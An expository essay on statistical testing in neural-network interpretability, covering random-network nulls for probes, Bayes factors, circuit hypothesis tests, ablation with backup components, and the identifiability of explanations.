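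Adding 1 to both numbers treats the trained network as one more draw from the null, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 altered networks and 0.0099 with 100. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the null distribution.

In a revision of November 2026, Méloux and colleagues report three examples. For the first, they averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. They did the same with 100 random reinitialisations of BERT. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test found no significant difference between the trained model and the random networks at any layer. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at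 each layer.

A random network still gives different words different activations, so the average activation over a sentence contains information about its words in scrambled form. With enough examples, a probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with negative reviews.

The researchers also trained probes to predict parts of speech in 500 sentences. The trained network did well at every layer compared with always guessing the most common label, but only its middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin.

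Testing every layer separately raises the chance of a false positive. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p ≤ 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires only one test, so it needs fewer random networks.

### The "world model" case

In the third example, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 39,585 places from a model's activations for their names. In the Llama-2 models, the probes explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variance (R²). Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

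Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-160m, a much smaller model. They kept its trained embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token, and randomised the later layers 100 times. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, far better than guessing (Z ≈ 100). Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, with a difference of up to about 25 standard deviations in the final layers.

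They conclude that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what its embeddings contain. The comparison with random layers doesn't establish this, because those layers lose information. A network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45, well above the random layers' 0.38. To show that the later layers add something, they would have to be compared with the embeddings. A difference of 25 standard deviations can also be a small improvement. If R² varied by only 0.002 between random networks, 25 standard deviations would be a difference of 0.05.

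In a larger model, the later layers do add something. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used the same places and found that averaging Pythia-2.8B's input embeddings over each name gave an R² of 0.52 for latitude, compared with 0.76 at a later layer. Barenholtz then used static word vectors as a different null. These summarise which words appear near each other in a large body of text, without a network processing the name. GloVe, a standard set, reached 0.47, but static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, where each entry is already matched to the right place, reached 0.79 on the places they covered, matching Pythia-2.8B.

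Pythia-2.8B therefore outperforms its own embeddings and ordinary word vectors but only matches the entry vectors. The comparison with the entry vectors is somewhat unfair, because Pythia must identify each place from its name alone. Still, it shows that a high R² can come from word associations without anything like a map. Predicting each place's latitude as the average for its country gives an R² of 0.96.

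### Why failing the test does not show absence

If a trained network fails to beat random ones, its activations may still contain the information, because the test measures only what training added. Méloux and colleagues make this point about the layers that failed the part-of-speech test. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so both kinds of network contain it.

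When a probe does almost as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, training may still have added something, because the gap can depend on how much data the probe receives. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs, an older type of network, with an untrained one. When the probe learned parts of speech from all the available sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one. When the probe learned from 1 per cent of the sentences, the untrained network did worse than every trained network and even worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent label.

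Their explanation is that a probe with plenty of data can memorise which labels go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations, and these probes did better on the untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. So training had made parts of speech easier to learn from few examples, but most of the difference disappeared when the probe had a lot of data.

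Whether trained and randomised networks look different also depends on the measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on randomised versions of them. A language model described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks. But in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

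A high p-value does not rule out a real effect. In the sentiment example, the advantage over random networks grew in the later layers. This growth could be real, but one trained network was not enough to establish it.

### Other nulls and the questions they answer

Random weights are only one way to build a null. Méloux and colleagues list several, and other researchers have used more.

| Null | Question it answers |
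|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training add anything to what the architecture and input provide? |
| Trained embeddings, later layers random | Do trained layers do better than random ones with the same input? |
| One block of layers reset | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Early checkpoint of the same network | Did the structure appear later in training? |
| Network trained on another task | Did this particular task produce the structure? |
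| Rotated activations | Are individual units special, or would any directions do? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the probe score this well if the labels had no link to the activations? |
| One random label for each word | How much can the probe achieve by memorising words? |

Whether a null is informative depends on the method being tested. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched the 256 units in one layer of an image network to visual concepts such as objects and textures. When they rotated the activations at random, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. The rotated layer contained the same information, so the match between units and concepts was a property of the network separate from the information in the layer. However, rotation does not change the results of a linear probe with an ordinary ridge penalty, so every null result would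 equal the observed one and p would be 1 however much the network had learned.

A shuffled-label test can be far too easy to pass. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied small networks that solve equations from physics, and tested whether their activations encode quantities such as individual terms of the equation. Every quantity passed a shuffling test, because shuffling destroys the quantity's smoothness and any network of this kind computes smooth functions. They instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as null networks. In a network trained on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an R² of 0.66, while 95 per cent of the null networks stayed below 0.08.

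How labels are randomised also affects what a control tests. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successful from failed hidden states, where the success rate varies with a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to test whether the probe detects more than the position. A second shuffles the real labels within each position, which tests whether the probe can separate successes from failures at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this second control.

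Two nulls can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to label parts of speech. Its accuracy was 96.6 per cent on the upper layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network, so training ELMo seemed to have added almost nothing. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict these labels. It scored 65.2 per cent on ELMo and 75.7 per cent on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied much less on recognising individual words in ELMo than in the untrained network, and so must have used something that ELMo had learned.

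Other researchers dispute how to interpret this control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always gets the same random label, although it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is simply to memorise the labels and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels was substantially lower with a random model than with the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so the control does not isolate the probe's ability to memorise.

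In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and trained autoencoders with some of the autoencoders' parts held at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, regardless of what the network has learned.

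### From null draws to a Bayes factor

Suppose the accuracies of probes on random networks are normally distributed with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.02, and the probe on the trained network has an accuracy of 0.74. This is two standard deviations above the mean, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.02. Calculating this p-value requires only the null distribution.

A Bayes factor also requires a prediction from the alternative hypothesis. Suppose that under the alternative, training changes the probe's accuracy by a true difference with distribution N(0, 0.03²). The trained network's accuracy then has a variance of 0.02² + 0.03² = 0.0013, and the Bayes factor is the ratio of the heights of two normal curves at 0.74:

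BF10 = N(0.74; 0.70, 0.0013) / N(0.74; 0.70, 0.0004) = 5.98 / 2.70 ≈ 2.2

As with the 103 networks, the p-value is significant but the evidence is only weak. BF10 would be 4.2 if we assumed that training could only raise the accuracy. That assumption isn't always safe, since Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks identified neighbouring words better than trained ones did.

A single trained network can provide only weak evidence for the null. Even if its accuracy were exactly 0.70, BF01 would be only 1.8. Four trained networks averaging 0.70 would raise BF01 to 3.2, if they vary as much as the random ones and share the same true difference. Adding random networks would not help, because it would make the estimate of the null distribution more precise without making the distribution itself narrower. The sentiment experiment had 100 random networks but only one trained BERT, so even an exact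 tie might have been inconclusive.

Earlier comparisons can suggest how large a difference to expect. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes for parts of speech did 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points better on the two layers of ELMo than on the untrained network. Zhang and Bowman found a gap of 3 points for parts of speech and 8 points for a more detailed grammatical labelling task. A prior with a standard deviation of 3 points fits these figures reasonably well, but they all concern grammar, and the differences for sentiment or truth may be larger or smaller.

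The Bayes factor also depends on the shape of the null distribution, because it uses the height of the null curve at the observed result. The p-value needs only a count of the null results that reach the observed one. Estimating the height is manageable at two standard deviations. At 25, as in the Pythia case, a normal curve is so low that the Bayes factor becomes enormous. A t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same variance would make it smaller by more than 120 orders of magnitude. A hundred draws are too few to distinguish the two shapes that far out. The p-value from those draws cannot go below 0.0099, so here it better reflects how much evidence they can provide.

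When the test concerns the network's own output rather than labels, zero may be the wrong null value. Patil and colleagues took their physical quantities from independent solutions because anything calculated from the output would correlate with the last layer even if the network had learned no physics. If random networks typically show a correlation of 0.3 between a probe's score and the margin between YES and NO, the same correlation in the trained network is a real association, but it isn't evidence that training produced it.

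### Choosing a null and choosing a prior

A p-value needs no prior, but it does need a null hypothesis, and the choice of null can matter far more than the choice of prior. In the constructed example, which compares the trained network with random ones, no normal prior centred on zero can raise BF10 above 2.24, although a very wide one would again favour the null. If the comparison is with guessing instead, and the accuracy of 0.74 means 740 correct answers out of 1,000 balanced sentences, BF10 under a flat prior on the accuracy is more than 10⁵⁰. The probe and its accuracy are the same, but the null hypothesis is now that the probe performs at chance, which is false even for a random network.

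People who disagree about the prior are asking the same question but expect differences of different sizes, while those who disagree about the null are often asking different questions and may both be right. For example, BERT's activations can contain information about sentiment, as the comparison with guessing shows, even if training added little that a linear probe could use.

Readers can also change the prior more easily than the null. If they know the observed accuracy and the mean and spread of the null results, they can recalculate the Bayes factor for another prior in a minute. To try another null, they need the network, the data and the probe. Méloux and colleagues point out that this often takes little computation, since rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the network, and they ask researchers to report which null they used.

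The claim being tested should narrow the choice of null. A claim that the network learned about geography during training should be tested against random weights, and a claim that the later layers compute where places are should be tested against the embeddings. Fixing the null in advance prevents a researcher from picking whichever one gives the better result. Patil and colleagues did something similar when they pre-registered five predictions for three new equations, and all five held.

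Heap and colleagues randomised weights in two ways, by drawing new values with the same mean and variance as the trained weights and by restoring the network's original starting weights. By several measures, the networks with redrawn weights were closer to the trained network than those with the starting weights, probably because the scale of the weights changes during training. A "random network" can therefore mean several different nulls, and a result that holds up only against the easiest null to beat deserves little confidence.

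## Circuits, and what switching a component off can show

If a probe does better on a trained network than on random ones, training must have produced the structure it detects, but the network may not use that structure when it answers. To find out whether it does, interpretability researchers switch off, or ablate, part of the network and measure how much its output changes. The part might be a layer, or a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components proposed as responsible for a behaviour.

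Later components still need input from the component that was switched off, so researchers have to supply a substitute. Some use zeros, and others use activations from a slightly altered prompt. For example, GPT-2 should continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. If a later component instead receives activations from a prompt in which the war begins in 1901, it still processes a sentence about a war but lacks the information that the answer must exceed 73.

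### Six circuits and five tests

An early formal treatment comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They represent a network as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges carry information between them, so a circuit is a set of edges. They then test three properties of an ideal circuit:

- Preservation: the circuit alone should do the task as well as the full model. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model, and the circuit fails if this share is clearly outside the range from 40 to 60 per cent.
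- Localisation: without the circuit, the network should lose the ability. The independence test checks whether the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. The test removes each edge in turn and compares the change with the effect of removing edges that the researchers had added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two belong to networks built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, so their correct circuits are known in advance. Other researchers had found the other four in trained models.

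| Circuit | Task | How often it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, two circuits | Reverse a sequence; count a symbol's share | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Complete "John gave an apple to" with the other person's name | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
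| Greater-than | Give a later year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a code comment | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main table lists the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges mattered significantly more than the random ones.

Two more flexible tests compare each circuit with 100 random circuits. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90 per cent of the random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90 per cent of the size of the model. The docstring and induction circuits passed when the random circuits were 30 per cent of the size of the model.

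The partial necessity test checks whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

These circuits are therefore much better than random selections, though far from ideal. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either much less faithful to the model. They also found that removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire network, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This happened when they replaced activations with those from altered prompts but not when they replaced them with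 zeros, so the result of an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the original activations.

### One of the tests with a Bayes factor

A circuit passes each of the three idealised tests if the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so a faulty circuit is more likely to pass when the test set is small. Suppose a circuit beats the full model on 2 of 10 prompts. The equivalence test gives p = 0.18, so the circuit passes, although the indirect-object circuit failed with a share of 24 per cent, which is closer to an even split. For the same 10 prompts, a Bayes factor that compares shares between 40 and 60 per cent with all other shares, using a flat prior within each range, favours a real difference by about 2 to 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

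The induction circuit passed the independence test with p = 0.67. We could measure how strongly the data support independence by replacing the p-value with a Bayes factor.

The outcome would be the remaining network's score on each text, paired with the full model's score on the same text. Under the null, the two scores are uncorrelated. The alternative predicts a positive correlation, because a network that keeps some of the ability should do best where the full model does best. We can use the earlier normal prior with τ = 0.3 for the effect size, restricted to positive values.

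The unit of observation should be the text, because tokens from the same text are not independent. The induction data contain 40 texts of 300 tokens each. If the correlation were exactly zero, 40 texts would give a BF01 of only 2.1. Treating all 12,000 tokens as independent would give a BF01 of 33, which looks like very strong evidence that the circuit contains everything relevant.

This version relies on a correlation, which can miss curved relationships that the original test would detect. Both networks may also perform better on some texts because the next token is common, so both hypotheses should include the token's frequency, just as the test of truth probes included whether each statement was true.

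### Why no change does not mean no role

A component can play a part in a behaviour even if ablating it on many prompts barely changes the output and the resulting BF01 is large, because other components can take over when it is ablated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is the change in that score when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers' outputs change in response.

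For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. After the researchers ablated one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred answer also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

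A toy model shows how far this can go. Let u be the input, x a component that copies it, and y the output:

x = u

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In normal operation, x supplies the whole output. If we set x to zero, the backup f supplies u instead, and the output stays the same. The total effect of x is exactly zero for every input, so testing more inputs would only raise BF01.

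Partial compensation can also hide a component's effect in a small study. Suppose a component adds 1 point to the answer's score, the effect of removing it has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and the prior for the average change is N(0, 0.5²). If the average drop in 20 prompts is 1 point, BF10 is about 1,700. If later layers restore 70 per cent of the lost score, the average drop is 0.3 and BF10 is 0.86. More prompts would reveal the remaining drop, but that drop would still understate the component's normal contribution. If the compensation were complete and the average change across 1,209 prompts were exactly zero, BF01 would be 17.

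Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate for missing components because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation. They warn that more important components may be more likely to have backups, in which case a small ablation effect could be especially misleading.

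Redundancy can have the same result even if no other component changes in response to the ablation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues describe a network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting just one component to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still copies X. Setting both to zero makes the output always 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination, because either cause alone is enough to produce the effect.

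Ablating components together can reveal such backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A network with 144 attention heads (the units that make up attention layers) has 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples. Researchers can also watch the later components during an ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did. For the redundant pair, setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is enough to show that A can affect the output, because the output changes to 1.

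Some layers also partly cancel each other's contributions when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to a network's activations. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites). The strength of the correction depended on the size of the earlier contribution. Ablating a layer therefore also removes some of the correction that would have followed, so the final change may be smaller than the layer's own output suggests. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the model used to study the indirect-object and greater-than circuits.

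A large BF01 after ablation therefore supports the narrower claim that the output barely changes on these inputs when someone makes this substitution and leaves the rest of the network intact. This is the right test of whether deleting the component would stop a behaviour, but it doesn't identify which components produced the behaviour.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

An explanation can also pass every test without being the only one that does. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence could single it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility.

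One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A search found 85 different circuits in it that reproduced its answers perfectly. The units in each circuit could be labelled as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in an average of 535.8 ways that matched the activations, giving 45,543 interpretations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could carry out their steps. They tested each mapping of steps to units by replacing a unit's activation with its value from another input, which had to change the output exactly as the same replacement would in the algorithm. Even so, 159 mappings passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

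As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

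These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. In a similar XOR network, two of the listed interpretations differ only in the gate they assign to the output unit. If the unit receives values P and Q, one interpretation computes "not P" and the other "Q and not P". They disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens for any of the four possible inputs. Forcing both values to 0 might distinguish them, but many people would consider the two interpretations practically the same. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed a test based on interventions.

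Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so it is uncertain how far these results extend. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. That seems fair, because the problem grew with size in the networks they could check.

### Whether different circuits are different explanations

In larger models, researchers can repeat the search for a circuit and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) does this for three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2. It measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

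Resampling the prompts from one data set 100 times gave an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated data sets. Resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data, so 0.56 may overstate the instability. The search settings could matter even more. For the greater-than task in one Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with similar error rates, 20 and 19 per cent. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086.

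Part of this variation comes from the network itself. Even when the researchers calculated each edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often about half its mean. The faster approximations that most searches use were even noisier.

Unstable results don't prove that several explanations fit equally well, since better estimates or more data might make the searches agree. A search can also give stable results when there is more than one explanation. In the network with two redundant components, an algorithm that always removes B first will report A every time, so the overlap between its results will be 1.

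Different circuits may also be parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. The model saw five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and had to produce the target. The task was always the same, but the words came from different frequency bands, from rare to common.

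In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 on average). The difference was statistically reliable and suggested that the circuits were specialised. To test whether it reflected different computations, the researchers took the edges common to all conditions and added those that appeared in only one band's circuits. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy.

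A method that cannot detect real differences would also make every circuit look interchangeable. The researchers therefore trained small networks on a task with two rules and confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The same analysis detected this difference, which makes the negative result for copying much more convincing.

Even so, the result doesn't rule out a slight specialisation. The extra edges helped their own band by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. The difference was significant when the substitutes came from altered prompts, but not when they were average activations (p ≥ 0.093 in every model). Bayat Makou and colleagues also note that their circuits do not separate token positions, or features within a component, where specialisation might still exist.

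This study weakens the argument from large numbers of circuits. If two circuits are interchangeable parts of a redundant mechanism, finding both doesn't mean there are two rival explanations of how the model copies, but it does undermine any claim that only one set of edges is responsible. The small XOR networks are a more serious problem, because some of their explanations involve different algorithms.

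### A posterior over explanations

Rather than choosing one explanation, researchers could calculate how probable each candidate is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this as future work:

p(explanation | data) ∝ p(data | explanation) × p(explanation)

If two explanations predict the same results, the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1, and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. A Bayes factor near 1 in a small study may change with more data, but this one will stay at 1 until someone runs an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results.

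For example, the network with two redundant components has four possible circuits: neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. Suppose our prior favours simplicity, so that each extra component halves a circuit's probability. Each circuit predicts the output as if the components outside it were always 0 and changing them had no effect.

| Circuit | Prior | After ordinary runs | After also setting A to 1 when X = 0 | After also setting B to 1 when X = 0 |
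|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 |

Ordinary runs rule out the empty circuit, but however many we observe, the other three circuits keep their relative prior probabilities. If all four started out equally probable, the remaining three would each have a probability of one third. We need the interventions to distinguish between them.

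Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, which people often defend as routine scientific practice, gives no reason to choose A over B in this example because they play identical roles in the network. It also puts the circuit with both components last of the three, although only that circuit predicts every intervention. Méloux and colleagues accept simplicity as a legitimate prior but deny that it always singles out one explanation. In the XOR experiments, preferring sparse circuits still left more than one candidate, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm because it uses one more unit.

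Realists reply that a network implements a particular algorithm whether or not current tests can identify it. On this view, a spread-out posterior reflects our ignorance and is a reason to do better experiments. The table partly supports this view, because two interventions were enough to settle the question. Researchers can also read every weight in a network and intervene as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

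However, the realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters at least as much on this view. The example was easy because we knew where the two pathways were. In a large model, a backup may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it. Adding interventions never enlarges the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but it may not reduce the set to one.

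Others take a pragmatic view and accept that several explanations may remain, as long as the one they use lets them predict and control the network's behaviour. This is reasonable when the explanations give the same predictions in the situations that matter. If they predict different behaviour on new kinds of input, choosing one for convenience could be a serious mistake.

Calculating a posterior for a large model would be difficult. A network's computations are deterministic, so researchers would have to specify how much error to allow each simplified explanation, and the results could depend on that choice as well as on the prior. Still, a posterior spread over several explanations can support conclusions that most of the plausible ones share. After the ordinary runs in the table, no circuit has a probability above 0.40, but the probability that A belongs to the circuit is 0.60.

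## Matching parts across brains and across trained networks

A finding that a component matters for a behaviour in one network may not hold in other networks. To test whether it does, a researcher has to find the corresponding component in each one. Brain researchers can usually match regions across people, because human brains have the same basic anatomy.

### A test that relies on shared regions

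Durante and Dunson (2014), in *Bayesian Inference and Testing of Group Differences in Brain Networks*, tested whether the brain's wiring is associated with creativity. From a larger data set they selected 19 people with creativity scores above 111 and 17 with scores below 90, roughly the top and bottom 15 per cent. They divided each brain into the same 68 regions, 34 in each hemisphere, and used diffusion imaging to record whether at least one white-matter fibre joined each pair of regions. Each brain is therefore represented by a list of 2,278 ones and zeros, one for each pair, and a given position in the list refers to the same pair in everyone.

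Their global null hypothesis is that every possible list has the same probability in both groups. There are 2^2278 possible lists, far too many to estimate one by one. Durante and Dunson therefore assumed that each brain belongs to one of at most 15 types, and that each type has its own probability for each connection. The two groups share the types but may contain them in different proportions:

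p(brain | group y) = Σ ν_hy p(brain | type h), summed over the types h

Here ν_hy is the proportion of type h in group y. Under the null hypothesis these proportions are the same in both groups, and under the alternative each group has its own.

Suppose there were only two types and we knew each person's type. If 12 of the 17 less creative people had type A but only 5 of the 19 more creative people did, a flat prior on the proportions would give a BF10 of about 12. In the real analysis we don't know the types, so the software infers them from the connections and averages over the possibilities.

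The prior on the proportions favours a small number of types, and at least four of the 15 types ended up with no people in them. Another prior gives each region a position in an abstract space, and regions with similar positions are more likely to be connected. This greatly reduces the number of unknowns and lets the data on one connection inform the estimates for others.

The posterior probability of a difference between the groups was 0.995. Durante and Dunson gave the two hypotheses even prior odds, so BF10 is about 199. When they randomly reassigned the creativity labels, the posterior probability was at most 0.2 in each of ten attempts, which means a BF01 of at least 4. The method therefore does not always find an association. However, comparing only the extremes of creativity makes a difference easier to detect, so the result is weak evidence of how strongly wiring and creativity are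 associated in the whole population.

They also tested each connection separately. For each pair of regions, they calculated a number, ρ, that is 0 if the connection is equally common in both groups and approaches 1 as the groups diverge. The null hypothesis for each pair was that ρ ≤ 0.1, and they reported a connection as different if the posterior probability that ρ > 0.1 exceeded 0.9.

With 2,278 tests, false positives are a concern. Durante and Dunson made no explicit correction for them and relied on the structure that the connections share in the model. They checked this approach on 100 simulated data sets with 20 regions each. Their method produced at least one false positive in 6 per cent of the data sets and missed about 6 per cent of the real differences. For separate tests with a standard correction, the figures were 40 and about 60 per cent. These results are encouraging, but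 they simulated the data from their own type of model, which gave their method an advantage.

In the real data, the more creative people had more connections between the hemispheres, mainly between the frontal lobes. In another simulation, each connection was equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in which connections occurred together. The global test detected this difference with a posterior probability above 0.99, but none of the local tests detected it. Testing a neural network's features one at a time could miss an association in the same way.

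Wang, Durante and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Network-Response Regression*, extended the approach to a continuous trait, IQ, in 114 people with scores from 86 to 144. Under their prior, people with similar scores tend to have similar wiring. The quantities that determine two people's expected connections have a prior correlation of about 0.90 if their scores differ by 10 points and 0.41 if they differ by 30, and each brain can also vary randomly around the trend. Connections between the left and right frontal lobes were more probable in people with higher IQs. Wang and colleagues estimated these trends but did not calculate a Bayes factor for them. The result resembles the one for creativity, but it isn't independent support because the two data sets seem to come from the same research group and may share participants.

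### Why "unit 1" has no meaning across networks

Both studies could compare the same pair of regions in every person. Trained networks have no common list of units, as a network with one input, x, and two hidden units can show. Network A calculates

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = 2h₁ + h₂

and network B calculates

h₁ = max(0, −x), h₂ = max(0, x), y = h₁ + 2h₂

| Input x | Units in network A | Units in network B | Output of both |
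|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 4 |
| −3 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Network B is network A with the two units and their weights swapped. The networks give the same output for every input, but unit 1 responds to positive numbers in A and to negative numbers in B. Training is equally likely to produce either order, and a layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that in networks of this kind, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged, but doubles the unit's activation. So even after someone has matched two units, the sizes of their activations may not be comparable.

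Comparing units by position without first matching them across networks would produce misleading evidence for the null. Suppose that every network has one unit whose average activation correlates with some behaviour at 0.6 across networks, but that this unit is equally likely to be in any of 768 positions. If the other units have the same average and spread but no association with the behaviour, the expected correlation for unit 1 is 0.6/768, or about 0.0008. As in the earlier example with τ = 0.3, about 1,100 networks with an observed correlation of zero would give a BF01 of 10. The calculation would be correct, but "unit 1" would refer to something different in each network.

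Where the next step in a network only adds up weighted activations, the units can also mix. Suppose two units have activations a and b, and the output is a. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives

a′ = (a − b)/√2 and b′ = (a + b)/√2

The network can still produce the same output by computing (a′ + b′)/√2, but the relevant number is now spread across both units instead of held in one. A function such as max(0, x), which acts on each unit separately, rules out most rotations. This may help explain why rotating an image network's activations removed most of the matches between units and concepts that Bau and colleagues had found. Even with such a function, a feature can involve many units, and a single unit can respond to several unrelated things.

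These problems affect only tests that refer to a particular part, such as a unit, an attention head or a numbered feature. The example with 103 networks avoided them because its representation score was the accuracy of a probe trained separately for each network. The probe's weights differ between networks, but "accuracy on true and false statements" means the same thing in all of them.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

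Networks from the same training procedure can differ in behaviour as well as in the order of their units. Reordering the units would match two networks that differed only in that order, but it cannot match networks that behave differently.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

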